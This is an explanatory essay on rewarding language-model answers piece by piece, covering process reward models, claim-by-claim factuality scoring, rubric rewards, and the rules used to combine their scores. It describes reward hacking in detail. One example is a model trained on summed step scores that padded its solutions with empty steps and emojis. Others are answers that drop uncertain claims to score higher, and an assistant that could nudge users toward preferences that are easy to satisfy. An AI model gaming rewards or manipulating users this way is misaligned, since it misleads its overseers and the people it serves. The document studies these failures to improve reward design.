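# What is missed when an answer is rewarded piece by piece

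## How an answer is cut into pieces, scored and turned into a reward

Modern language models are trained partly by scoring the answers they write and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This score is called the reward. When a question has one right result, a program can base the reward only on whether the model's final answer matches it, which is called an outcome reward. Most requests can't be checked this way. A biography can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, and a long calculation can reach the right number through wrong steps. Many training methods therefore cut an answer into pieces, score each piece, and combine the scores into a single number.

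But some faults can't be found in any single piece. Two statements can contradict each other even if each would pass on its own. An answer can also repeat itself, leave out the one thing the reader needed, or put true statements in a misleading order. Whether a piecewise reward penalises these faults depends on what the scorer receives when it scores a piece and how the designer combines the scores. It is easy to blame one of these for a failure caused by the other.

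### Steps, claims and criteria

In mathematics, the piece is usually a reasoning step, often a single line of a worked solution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a process reward model (PRM) as a model that outputs a score at every step of a chain of reasoning. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues built one at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Human labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels, and the PRM learned to predict them.

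Factual prose is usually cut into atomic claims, short statements that each carry a single piece of information. *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes the standard procedure. One model extracts the claims from a text, and a second stage checks each claim against a reference source such as Wikipedia. The text's factual precision is the share of its claims that the source supports. The procedure assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source does not conflict with itself, and that every claim matters equally. The last assumption is a large one, because it gives a warning about a dangerous drug interaction the same weight as a statement of the tablet's colour.

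For open-ended requests, such as medical questions, designers use a rubric, which is a checklist of weighted criteria written for one prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model uses a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, and labels each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Another language model, the judge, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. A "piece" here is whatever content a criterion covers.

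The model determines how many steps or claims its answer contains, but not how many criteria the answer is scored on, because the rubric is written before the answer.

### How much of the answer the scorer receives

A local score is the score of one piece. It is context-blind if it would stay the same whatever the other pieces contained. There are roughly three degrees of context-blindness among scorers.

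Some scorers receive only the piece itself. The best-known measure of factual precision works this way, and *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) shows what can go wrong. An American football figure and a swimmer were both named Dick Hanley. A paragraph that blends their lives can score 100%, because Wikipedia supports each claim about "Dick Hanley" when it is checked separately. Checking against a consistent source ensures that the supported claims don't strictly contradict each other, but only if each claim still identifies its original subject. Some newer methods use the neighbouring sentences when they extract a claim, according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026). That can restore the person behind a "he", but it does not by itself give the checker the other claims to compare.

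Most PRMs receive more: the question and all the earlier steps. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, write the score of step t as

r_t = f(s_t | q, s_1, …, s_{t−1}),

where q is the question and s_t the step. Nothing after step t enters the formula. Such a scorer can mark down a step that contradicts or repeats an earlier one, but it cannot go back and lower the earlier one. Whether it marks down repetition in practice depends on its training. Lightman and colleagues told labellers to call a step neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, which is the natural label for a restatement. In the early phase of labelling, some solutions got stuck in long runs of such steps. When it came to scoring, the team counted neutral as positive, since this worked slightly better for picking correct solutions. So the labels held some information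 about idle steps, and the scoring threw it away.

Rubric judges usually receive the whole answer but typically return a separate verdict for each criterion, and Gunjal and colleagues want every criterion to be assessable in isolation. If a criterion asks whether an answer tells the patient to call an ambulance, the judge can read all ten paragraphs and correctly return "yes", even though the advice comes in the ninth. The reward keeps only the verdicts, so a rubric reward misses things mainly because of how it combines them.

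### Rules for combining the scores

An aggregation rule is the function that turns the local scores into one number. For n scores s_1, …, s_n the common ones are:

- **Sum:** s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n.
- **Mean:** the sum divided by n.
- **Minimum:** the lowest of the scores.
- **Product:** s_1 × s_2 × … × s_n.
- **Conjunctive rule:** each criterion in a group passes or fails, and the group earns its credit only if all of them pass.

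The documentation of scorio, a software library for ranking model outputs, explains the minimum of the step scores by saying that a chain of reasoning is only as correct as its weakest step. It describes the product as the joint correctness of all the steps. Lightman and colleagues used the product because, if each score is the probability that a step is correct, multiplying the scores gives the probability that every step is correct. Strictly, this holds only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps being correct. Using the minimum instead lowered the share of problems solved only slightly, from 78.2% to 77.6%. They also noted that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps.

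The rules that make sense for combining step scores depend on what the scores mean. Some PRMs learn from simulated continuations, so a step's score estimates the chance of reaching the right final answer from that step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that multiplying these estimates is a mistake, because the estimate at the last step already takes all the earlier steps into account. For those models, the last score alone did better than the product or the minimum.

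The default for rubrics is a weighted sum of the criterion scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) separates the weights, which rescale each criterion's contribution, from the aggregation rule, which determines how the scores combine. Changing the weights does not change the rule. Gunjal and colleagues, for instance, gave Essential criteria a weight of 1.0, Important ones 0.7 and Optional ones 0.3. An answer that fails an Essential criterion can fully make up the loss by meeting one more Important criterion and one more Optional one. Such compensation is possible with any positive weights, though a heavy enough weight makes failing a criterion hard to offset.

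The conjunctive rule is meant to stop credit on some criteria from compensating for failure on others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes a version in which the designer sorts the criteria into a few groups, and an answer that fails one criterion loses the whole group's weight. Credit still adds up across groups, so this reduces compensation but doesn't eliminate it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a gate instead. The reward drops to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two of them, and otherwise it is the weighted sum.

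### From a reward to a change in behaviour

Best-of-N selection is a less risky way to use a reward than training, because it leaves the model unchanged. The model writes N answers, and the user gets the one with the highest reward. Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM this way, with up to 1,860 solutions per problem. At worst, a flawed reward leads to a poor choice among answers the model would have written anyway.

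Reinforcement learning changes the model, which researchers call the policy because they treat it as something that chooses what to write. In the set-up of Gunjal and colleagues, the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge's verdicts are used to compute a reward for each answer. The GRPO algorithm then makes answers that score above their group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Over many prompts, habits that raise the reward become more common, including some that were rare at the start.

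Reinforcement learning also has its own aggregation rule. The standard value of a step is the expected sum of the rewards from that step on, with later rewards discounted. A designer who rewards every step and changes nothing else has therefore chosen the sum, perhaps without meaning to. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) observe in *Stop Summation* that the range of this value grows with the number of steps, whereas the range of a minimum does not. They report that training on summed step scores collapsed almost at once.

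Reward hacking is the general name for what can go wrong here. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish the true objective, which developers want but cannot measure directly, from the proxy reward, which they can compute. Reward hacking occurs when training moves the policy towards answers that raise the proxy reward and lower the true objective. This can happen without any intent on the model's part, as long as such answers exist and training finds them.

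### Four faults and four rules

An invented example shows how the rules work. Someone asks how to clear a blocked kitchen sink with a chemical drain cleaner. The model replies with four sentences, and a context-blind scorer gives each one the score shown in brackets.

1. "Pour the drain cleaner into the plughole." (0.9)
2. "Leave the cleaner in the pipe for thirty minutes." (0.9)
3. "Flush the pipe with plenty of cold water." (0.9)
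4. "Never mix drain cleaner with another cleaning product, because the mixture can give off toxic gas." (0.8)

The warning scores a little lower because not every mixture gives off gas. Four changes would each make the answer worse. The first repeats the sentence about flushing three more times. The second drops the warning. The third adds "Rinse the cleaner out after five minutes at most". This also scores 0.9, because five minutes is sound advice for some products, as thirty is for others, but nobody can follow both instructions. The fourth moves the flushing to the start, so the reader rinses the pipe, pours in the cleaner, waits, and leaves it there.

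| Version of the answer | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5 | 0.875 | 0.8 | 0.583 |
| Flushing repeated three more times | 6.2 | 0.886 | 0.8 | 0.425 |
| Warning dropped | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Contradictory instruction added | 4.4 | 0.88 | 0.8 | 0.525 |
| Flushing moved to the front | 3.5 | 0.875 | 0.8 | 0.583 |

Repetition nearly doubles the sum. It also slightly raises the mean, because the repeated sentence scores above the original answer's average. *EST-PRM* (2026), a study of how PRMs respond to altered reasoning, proves that under a mean, inserting restatements cannot raise the score if they score lower on average than the original steps. The minimum does not change. Only the product falls, and it falls because the answer is longer. Three new and useful sentences scoring 0.9 each would have lowered it by the same amount.

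If the model drops the warning, the sum falls by 0.8, as it would for any other piece with that score. The mean and the minimum rise because the warning was the lowest-scoring piece, and the product rises because removing any piece that scores below 1 raises it. The minimum and the product are strict about errors, but they also reward the model for leaving out its least certain sentence. Factual precision is a mean, so it has the same weakness. *FActScore* (2023), which introduced the measure for atomic claims, acknowledges that a model can score higher by stating fewer facts.

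Experimental evidence indicates that the product's bias toward solutions with missing steps affects which solutions are selected. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) took pools of 32 model-written solutions to mathematics problems, deleted one logically necessary step from a solution, added the damaged copy to the pool, and checked whether the selected solution changed. Across seven scoring models and two problem sets, the selection changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean, which corrects the product for length, in all 14 comparisons. The average difference was 9.6 percentage points. For the scorer from the Qwen family of models, the difference was only one or two points and not clearly distinguishable from chance. A changed selection does not necessarily mean a wrong final answer, since a solution can lose a step and keep its result.

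The contradictory instruction raises the sum and the mean and leaves the minimum unchanged. The product falls, again because of length. Reordering the answer changes none of these scores. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) reports a similar result with real texts, where a standard claim-by-claim measure did no better than chance at telling true summaries from misleading rearrangements of the same events.

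A conjunctive rule would not help if the items to pass were the answer's own sentences. With a pass mark of 0.5, every version would earn full credit. If a rubric instead included the criterion "warns against mixing products", the version without the warning would fail it and lose the group's credit. The criterion, written in advance, detects the omission, and the rule only determines how much credit the answer loses for it.

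Some faults in the table are more dangerous than others. Training pushes the policy towards a fault that raises the reward, but if a fault leaves the reward unchanged, whether it appears depends on the policy's existing habits and on the task. *Object Aligner* (2026) tested a reward that ignored the order of items, in experiments that optimised a model's prompt rather than the model itself. On tasks where the order was the answer, prompts tuned with this reward scored only 0.39 to 0.58 when the test took order into account, and prompts tuned with a reward that counted order scored 0.33 to 0.48 higher. On a trip-planning task, the reward that ignored order did almost as well as the other, because the model had to work out which city followed which to find a valid itinerary, and it then listed the cities in that order.

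### What no rule can recover

A rule is order-independent if its result depends only on the collection of local scores, counting repeats, and not on their positions. The sum, mean, minimum and product are all order-independent. Any such rule must give the same reward to two answers that have the same collection of scores, as in the last row of the table.

This argument doesn't strictly apply to rules that take positions into account, but they can still fail. Moving the flushing to the front leaves the list of scores unchanged at 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, so a rule that used only the last score, or gave each position its own weight, would fail as well.

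Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, prove a broader version. They study the short records that an AI agent keeps of past conversations, such as "The user moved to Boston because of the new job". If a checker receives only the facts mentioned, the move and the job, and not the "because", it cannot tell a justified "because" from an invented one, and neither can any later stage of scoring. Liu and Zhao add that using a single number does not cause the failure, since a checker that read the full record and the full history could return one number and be right every time. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem in training. A reward that compresses quality into a score puts quite different behaviours in one "equivalence class", which may contain both a valid proof and a fabricated one.

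In Liu and Zhao's test, the choice of rule for combining scores made a threefold difference to how many unsupported records were caught, but even the best result was half that of checking each record whole. They scored the parts of each record separately with one Qwen model and then tried several rules. The mean caught 10.1% of unsupported records, the minimum 26.6%, and a softened form of "all parts must hold" 30.4%. The same model caught 60.8% when it judged each record whole. This is not a pure demonstration of their theorem, because the parts included relations like "because", so the separate scores could have carried the missing information, though they mostly did not. The gap also depends on the prompt. Tuning narrowed the differences between the leading ways of presenting a record, but checking atomic claims remained behind even with the best of nine prompts.

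Sometimes the error is in a link between steps that nobody scored. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked which film, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*, has the director who was born first. The model correctly establishes who directed each film and when each director was born, concludes that the director of *Moonstruck* was born earlier, and then answers "Please Give". Every step is sound, but the answer contradicts them. Of 313 responses whose reasoning missed the question or failed to establish the submitted answer, 145 had no unsound step. When set to wrongly flag no more than 5% of reliable responses, three standard tools that check claims against evidence caught at most 11% of those 145. No rule for combining step scores would have caught the film error, because no step had a low score. A scorer that treated the final answer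 as another piece and checked it against the earlier steps could easily have caught it.

Part of the problem lies in how the scores are combined, and more accurate scoring does not fix it. In the drain cleaner example, a scorer that is given the earlier sentences recognises the instruction to rinse after five minutes as a contradiction and scores it 0.1 instead of 0.9. Adding that instruction then lowers the mean to 0.72, the minimum to 0.1 and the product to 0.058, but raises the sum from 3.5 to 3.6. If scores cannot be negative, adding a piece never lowers their sum, however bad the piece and however accurate the scorer. Negative scores for bad pieces would fix this example, but the model could still make up the deduction by adding more good pieces. The problem is even clearer with the rubric, where an Essential criterion counts the same as an Important one plus an Optional one, even if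 the judge reads the whole answer and gets every verdict right.

Piecewise rewards can therefore fail in two ways. The first is a loss of information, where the scorer assesses each piece without its surroundings and the scores do not reflect a contradiction between pieces or a misleading order. The second is a distortion of incentives, where the scores contain the needed information but the rule that turns them into a reward still rewards the wrong thing. Either fault can produce the same bad answer. An experiment can distinguish them by changing the rule while keeping the scores fixed, or by changing what the scorer receives while keeping the rule fixed.

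Zheng's benchmark does the former. In the undamaged pools, the product and the geometric mean used the same Qwen step scores but selected different solutions on 121 of 500 problems in one set and 216 of 500 in the other. An evaluation of final answers alone would have found almost no difference between the two rules, since the number of correct answers was 447 under both in the first set and 372 against 369 in the second.

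## The case for scoring pieces separately

Designers accept these risks because a single score for a whole answer has serious problems too. Someone comparing two long answers has to find the errors in both and decide how much each matters. The resulting score does not identify the sentence at fault, so the training algorithm has to infer it from many other scored answers. Lightman and colleagues point out that this inference is hardest on difficult problems. Most of a model's solutions to them contain a mistake somewhere, so marking another one wrong adds little information.

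Scoring the pieces separately makes each judgment smaller and ties it to a particular place in the answer. It also leaves a record, so a person can later see which steps or claims the reward favoured, which isn't possible with a single score for the whole answer.

### Right answers reached by wrong steps

Mathematics shows most clearly what an outcome reward misses. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared two ways of training on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems with whole-number answers. One model learned only from final answers, by writing many solutions to each problem and training on those that reached the right number. The other imitated worked solutions written by people.

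The team measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong result, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step. The models wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the team picked one by majority vote, with a PRM, or with an outcome reward model (ORM), which predicts whether a solution's final answer is right.

| Training | How the solution was picked | Final-answer error | Trace error |
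|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training give similar final answers but very different reasoning. In one solution from the model trained on final answers, Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", yet the solution earns full marks under an outcome reward because its total, 12, is correct.

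These results are good evidence against rewarding outcomes alone, but weaker evidence for scoring steps. Replacing the ORM with a PRM lowered trace error only from 4.4% to 3.5%, and the annotators disagreed too often for that difference to mean much. The ORM had also learned something about steps without step labels, since its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time but the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the ORM than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other subjects, because in mathematics wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

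Six months later, Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for step labels, using harder problems and far more labels. They tested their reward models on 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, with 100 solutions to choose from for each question. The process reward model (PRM) picked a correct solution for 72.9% of the questions, the outcome reward model (ORM) for 63.8% and majority voting for 61.3%. The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the team also ran a smaller, fairer comparison. They used their large PRM to label one set of solutions, either step by step or as a whole, and trained small reward models on each kind of label. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data.

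Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores only to choose among finished solutions, so their results don't show what a model would learn to write if a PRM rewarded it.

Safety is another argument for judging each action separately. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant that repeatedly deals with the same users. If training rewards total user satisfaction, the assistant can gain by nudging users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its merits, regardless of what happens later, the assistant earns nothing extra by changing users' preferences.

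Human step labels are expensive, and labels from simulated continuations are a cheaper substitute. *MM-PRM* (2025) rates the versions that sample continuations by tree search as the most effective. Replacing human labels weakens the argument from inspection, because a step then scores well if it tends to lead to the right result, whether or not a person would endorse it.

### Separate rewards for separate faults

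Prose usually has no final number to check, so the natural alternative to piecewise scoring is judging which answer people prefer overall. Wu, Hu and colleagues tested piecewise rewards on two tasks in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023).

The simpler task was to make GPT-2, an early language model, write less toxic text. An existing classifier supplied a toxicity score T between 0 and 1. One version of the training used a single reward, 1 − T, for the finished text. The other rewarded each sentence y_j by the change it made:

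r_j = T(y_1, …, y_{j−1}) − T(y_1, …, y_j).

If the text has a toxicity of 0.1 after the first sentence and 0.6 after the second, the second sentence receives a reward of −0.5. When these rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the toxicity before the first sentence minus the toxicity of the finished text. This total equals the single reward apart from a constant, as long as later rewards are not discounted. The only difference is that the penalty goes to the sentence that raised the toxicity. The sentence rewards reduced toxicity to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the single reward, and the text was more fluent. This is the cleanest evidence that locating errors helps, because the same classifier supplied both rewards. It also shows that adding up scores need not distort anything if each score measures what a piece adds to the pieces before it.

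The other task was answering factual questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked three kinds of fault, each at its own scale:

- **Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence:** marked on parts of sentences.
- **False or unverifiable statements:** marked on sentences.
- **Missing information:** marked once for the whole answer.

The team trained a reward model for each kind. Leaving aside a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the reward for an answer y to a question x was

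R(x, y) = Σ_k w_k Σ_j R_k(x, y, j),

where k runs over the kinds of fault, j over the pieces at that scale, and w_k is a weight.

Human evaluators compared a model trained on piecewise rewards with one trained on overall preferences. The piecewise model's answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. It also made fewer factual errors. For overall quality, the evaluators preferred the piecewise model in 61 of 200 cases and the other in 49, a gap that could easily be chance.

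The reward models give stronger evidence that narrow questions are easier to judge. Given two answers, the completeness model picked the one people had judged more complete 70.9% of the time, while the overall preference model matched people's choices only 57.2% of the time. Annotators needed about six minutes per question for either kind of feedback. But the completeness model scored whole answers, so the gain in this comparison came from narrowing the question rather than shortening the text.

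Wu and colleagues also gave repetition its own penalty within the relevance reward, and the model that applied it had the entire answer as input. Even so, training barely reduced irrelevance, repetition and incoherence compared with the starting model. This may be partly because the reward model classified only 69.6% of sentence parts correctly.

The three rewards also depended on one another, since each was safe to maximise only alongside the others. When the team removed the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the supplied passages. This increased the average answer from 102 to 179 words or word fragments and sharply raised the completeness score. When the team removed the factuality reward, the model answered briefly and invented more.

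### Checking a text claim by claim

The claim-by-claim approach to factual precision began as a way of comparing models. *FActScore* set out the procedure in 2023, using biographies because they consist mostly of specific, checkable facts. Its automated version has five steps:

1. The model under test answers the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by a person's name. Refusals do not count.
2. A language model splits each sentence of the biography into atomic claims.
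3. For each claim, a search system retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page.
4. A language model reads the passages and the claim, and decides whether the claim is true.
5. The score is the share of claims that pass.

For an answer y with a set of claims A_y and a knowledge source C, the formula is

f(y) = (1/|A_y|) Σ_{a ∈ A_y} 1[C supports a],

where the term in the sum is 1 if the source supports claim a and 0 otherwise. A model's score is the average of f over the prompts it answers.

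Sentences were too large a unit to score. In biographies by the 2022 version of ChatGPT, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so a single verdict on any of these sentences would have been wrong about part of it. Scoring smaller units also showed what a whole-answer score could not, that claims were less accurate the later they came in the biography. This was true of all three models that human annotators checked.

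Checking by hand cost $4 per biography. The best automated versions came within two percentage points of the human scores, but an accurate average does not guarantee accurate individual verdicts. For the ChatGPT biographies, one automated checker estimated a precision of 58.7%, close to the human figure of 58.3%, while another, which used ChatGPT as the checker, estimated 65.1%. Yet the second was better at identifying unsupported claims, with an F1 score of 80.2 against 70.5. (F1 is high only if a checker catches most of the unsupported claims and raises few false alarms.) The first checker's average was accurate because it accepted about as many unsupported claims as it rejected supported ones. That does no harm when ranking models, but a reward based on its verdicts would reinforce and penalize the wrong sentences.

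Two systems from 2024 extended the procedure beyond biographies. In SAFE, Wei and colleagues kept FActScore's instructions for splitting but added a step that rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "he" with a name. Another step discards claims not worth checking. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE used GPT-3.5 as its language model and Google Search instead of a fixed encyclopaedia. The choice of source may matter less than one would expect. *FactAlign* (2024) swapped Google for Wikipedia when evaluating models trained for factuality, and its counts still correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. SAFE also introduced F1@K, which measures both how many supported facts an answer contains and what share of its facts are supported.

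Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that both systems try to split everything, including advice, opinions and jokes. Splitting can also make a system count one fact several times. From one sentence about Longwood House, SAFE extracted the claims that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world.

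VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could settle. It processes one sentence at a time but shows the model up to three sentences before it and one after, so that each claim is complete and needs no rewriting. Human raters preferred its list of claims to SAFE's in 93% of judgments. However, the raters were told to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to reduce.

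Small claims can be hard to check, even for people. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%, often because a claim was too vague or because nothing confirmed the connection between its parts. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a model can score low because the search failed, even if its claims were true.

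Splitting an answer into claims also introduces errors. In *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) define an atomic claim partly by context independence, meaning a reader can judge its truth without the surrounding text. They had people split 500 Chinese answers into 4,956 such claims and asked language models to do the same. The best model, which they trained for the task, reached an F1 of about 66 against the human lists, even when close paraphrases counted as matches.

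The basic procedure is still in use, although the models it was built on have been superseded. *OpenFActScore* reproduced it in 2025 as open-source software. Recent work has concentrated on how answers are split into claims. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) cites two systems, from 2025 and 2026, that use reinforcement learning to train the splitter to produce claims that suit a particular checker.

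### What splitting exposes and what it loses

The main advantage of scoring pieces separately is that true statements can no longer mask a false one. Tran and colleagues give an example from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. It contains two contradictory versions of a sentence about a gene variant called APOE4. Both state that the variant increases the production of one protein and increases a chemical change in another, thereby "delaying" the degeneration of certain neurons in one version and "causing" it in the other. When a checking model judged each sentence whole, it rated both as supported, because the evidence for the first two parts outweighed the third. When it judged the parts separately, it accepted all three parts of the "delaying" version and rejected only the last part of the "causing" version.

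Splitting isolated the disputed part, but the checker may then have misjudged it. The published labels mark "causing" as the false version. The labels are probably backwards, since APOE4 is the best-known genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, in which neurons degenerate.

The example also depends on how the verdicts are combined. Tran and colleagues describe a majority vote over the parts in one place, and in another a rule that one refuted part refutes the whole sentence. Under a majority vote, the sentence with one rejected part would still pass, two to one, and its factual precision would be 67%. Splitting lets the checker see the false part, but the whole sentence fails only under the stricter rule.

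Their largest improvement, 26 percentage points, also came on SciFact, so it is only as reliable as those labels. On LIAR-PLUS, a collection of political statements, splitting raised accuracy from 51% to 67%. On the other three collections, it helped by about two points or less.

The same tests show that careless splitting can reduce accuracy. When Tran and colleagues replaced their own splitting instructions with FActScore's, accuracy was 9 points lower than without splitting on one collection and 20 points lower on another. In the cases they examined, splitting had removed important words. A claim about 1,000 years lost its number, and a report of what people "said they thought" became a statement of what they believed.

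### When adding up the scores is right

Even when each piece is scored perfectly, adding or averaging the scores is justified only if the value of each piece to the reader does not depend on what the other pieces contain.

Decision theory has an exact version of this assumption, called mutual preferential independence, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Take an answer with a fixed number of pieces, and hold some of them constant while the others vary. The condition requires that the reader's ranking of the possible versions never depends on what the constant pieces say, whichever pieces they are. If there are at least three pieces that matter, and some technical requirements such as continuity hold, then there are functions v_1, …, v_n for which

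v(x_1, …, x_n) = v_1(x_1) + … + v_n(x_n)

ranks all the answers correctly.

Piecewise rewards usually rely on more than the theorem guarantees. The theorem establishes that some sum works, but not that the weights can be equal, so FActScore's equal weighting is an additional assumption. The theorem also compares only answers that have the same set of pieces, so it does not cover a model that can raise its total by writing more of them.

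A list of museums with their opening hours roughly meets the condition. A mistake in one entry leaves the other entries as useful as before, and correcting two mistakes is worth about twice as much as correcting one. The reward can reasonably be a sum of the entries' scores, perhaps with more weight on the popular museums. Much of a biography is similar, which is one reason claim-by-claim checking worked so well there.

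A derivation does not meet the condition. Lightman and colleagues' PRM failed to catch the error in a solution about two people who each draw a ball from a bag and put it in the other's. The first eight steps are sound, but the ninth counts five favourable outcomes where there are ten. The last two steps follow correctly from that count and give a probability of 1/6 instead of 1/3. A scorer that checked only whether each step followed from the ones before would pass ten of the eleven steps, for a mean of 91%. The solution is worthless to someone who needs the probability, and the miscount leaves the correct division at the end with no value.

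Multiplying the scores still relies on the assumption when every score is above zero. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so for a fixed number of steps, the product ranks solutions exactly as the sum of log scores does. One bad step can cancel the value of all the others only if it scores zero.

Early work on step scoring dealt with this dependence in the labels instead. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution and labelled every step from that point on as incorrect, even if its arithmetic was correct. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake. The best evidence for scoring steps therefore comes from PRMs trained on labels that took earlier steps into account.

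FActScore's human annotators did something similar with facts. One biography said the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in three television programmes, but Wikipedia confirmed only one of the appearances. The annotators gave credit for the claim that this programme is a TV show, but marked the same claim about the other two as irrelevant, because it mattered only if she had appeared in them. An irrelevant claim earns nothing and still counts in the denominator, so the value of a true statement depended on whether a different statement was true. The automated checker can only mark claims as true or false, not irrelevant.

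## The case for changing how step scores are combined

Better labels improve a PRM's scores, but a training algorithm still has to turn those scores into a reward, and the standard algorithms add them up. Some researchers argue that adding the scores causes most of the damage, because it spoils the useful information they contain. Their best evidence comes from experiments that keep the PRM fixed and change only the rule for combining its scores. The underlying problem is much older than language models.

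### Why a simulated bicycle rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their account of the first experiments in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning a reward on half of every lap.

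Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move loses the agent 1 point, and reaching the goal earns it 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward followed by a move back now earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1 point, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

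Researchers call such extra rewards shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper from which the slides take their title, found a form of shaping that cannot cause this failure. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

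F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the extra rewards along a path s_0, s_1, …, s_n add up to

[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_{n−1})] = Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_0).

In this telescoping sum, every potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. A loop ends where it began, so its total is zero. If the four positions in Klassen's example have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still adds an extra 3, but a move back now subtracts an extra 3, and the round trip loses 2 overall.

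With discounting, the middle terms still cancel, and the total is γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s_0). If every episode ends in the same final state, with a potential of zero, shaping lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, Φ(s_0), so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the original rewards, apart from rescaling them, can make an inferior policy optimal unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task.

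Unlike the sentence-by-sentence toxicity reward that Wu and colleagues used, a plain sum of PRM scores does not cancel in this way. Each acceptable step earns its score, just as each move towards the goal earned a reward in the bicycle example, and that score still counts if the solution gets no further.

### How padding paid off in a language model

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, documented the first clear case in language models. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested it on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Leaving aside a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the reward for a solution s to a question q was

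α Σ_k r(q, p^(k)) + Correct(q, s),

where p^(k) is the solution up to step k, r is the PRM's score for that step, α is a weight, and the last term rewards a correct final answer.

To label the PRM's training data, the team had a larger model continue from each step eight times. They labelled the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. This rule will usually count a step that contributes nothing as correct, because the right answer is still as reachable as it was before the step.

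Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the test problems. Training on final answers alone raised this to 30.6%. When the team added the summed PRM scores, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data and kept falling in later passes. Solutions became longer and their steps shorter, until some steps were a single word or an emoji.

In one example, the task was to find the tenth term of a sequence. The solution began with "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". The PRM scored these steps between 0.93 and 0.98, although none contained any mathematics. An emoji much later in the solution scored 0.20, followed by "ready" at 0.12 and "nothing" at 0.13. The total return was 146.42, while a correct final answer added only 5.

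Both faults described earlier appear here. The PRM wrongly scored "Solve" at 0.93. It correctly gave the emoji and the single words low scores, but these steps still increased the summed reward because their scores were above zero.

Gao and colleagues confirmed the diagnosis without any training. They took a solution to a problem about sharing out baseball cards and lengthened it in three ways: by adding nonsense such as "Step done" at the end, by repeating a step from the middle, and by repeating the final sentence. When the step scores were summed, the versions with nonsense or a repeated middle step received a much higher total reward than the original.

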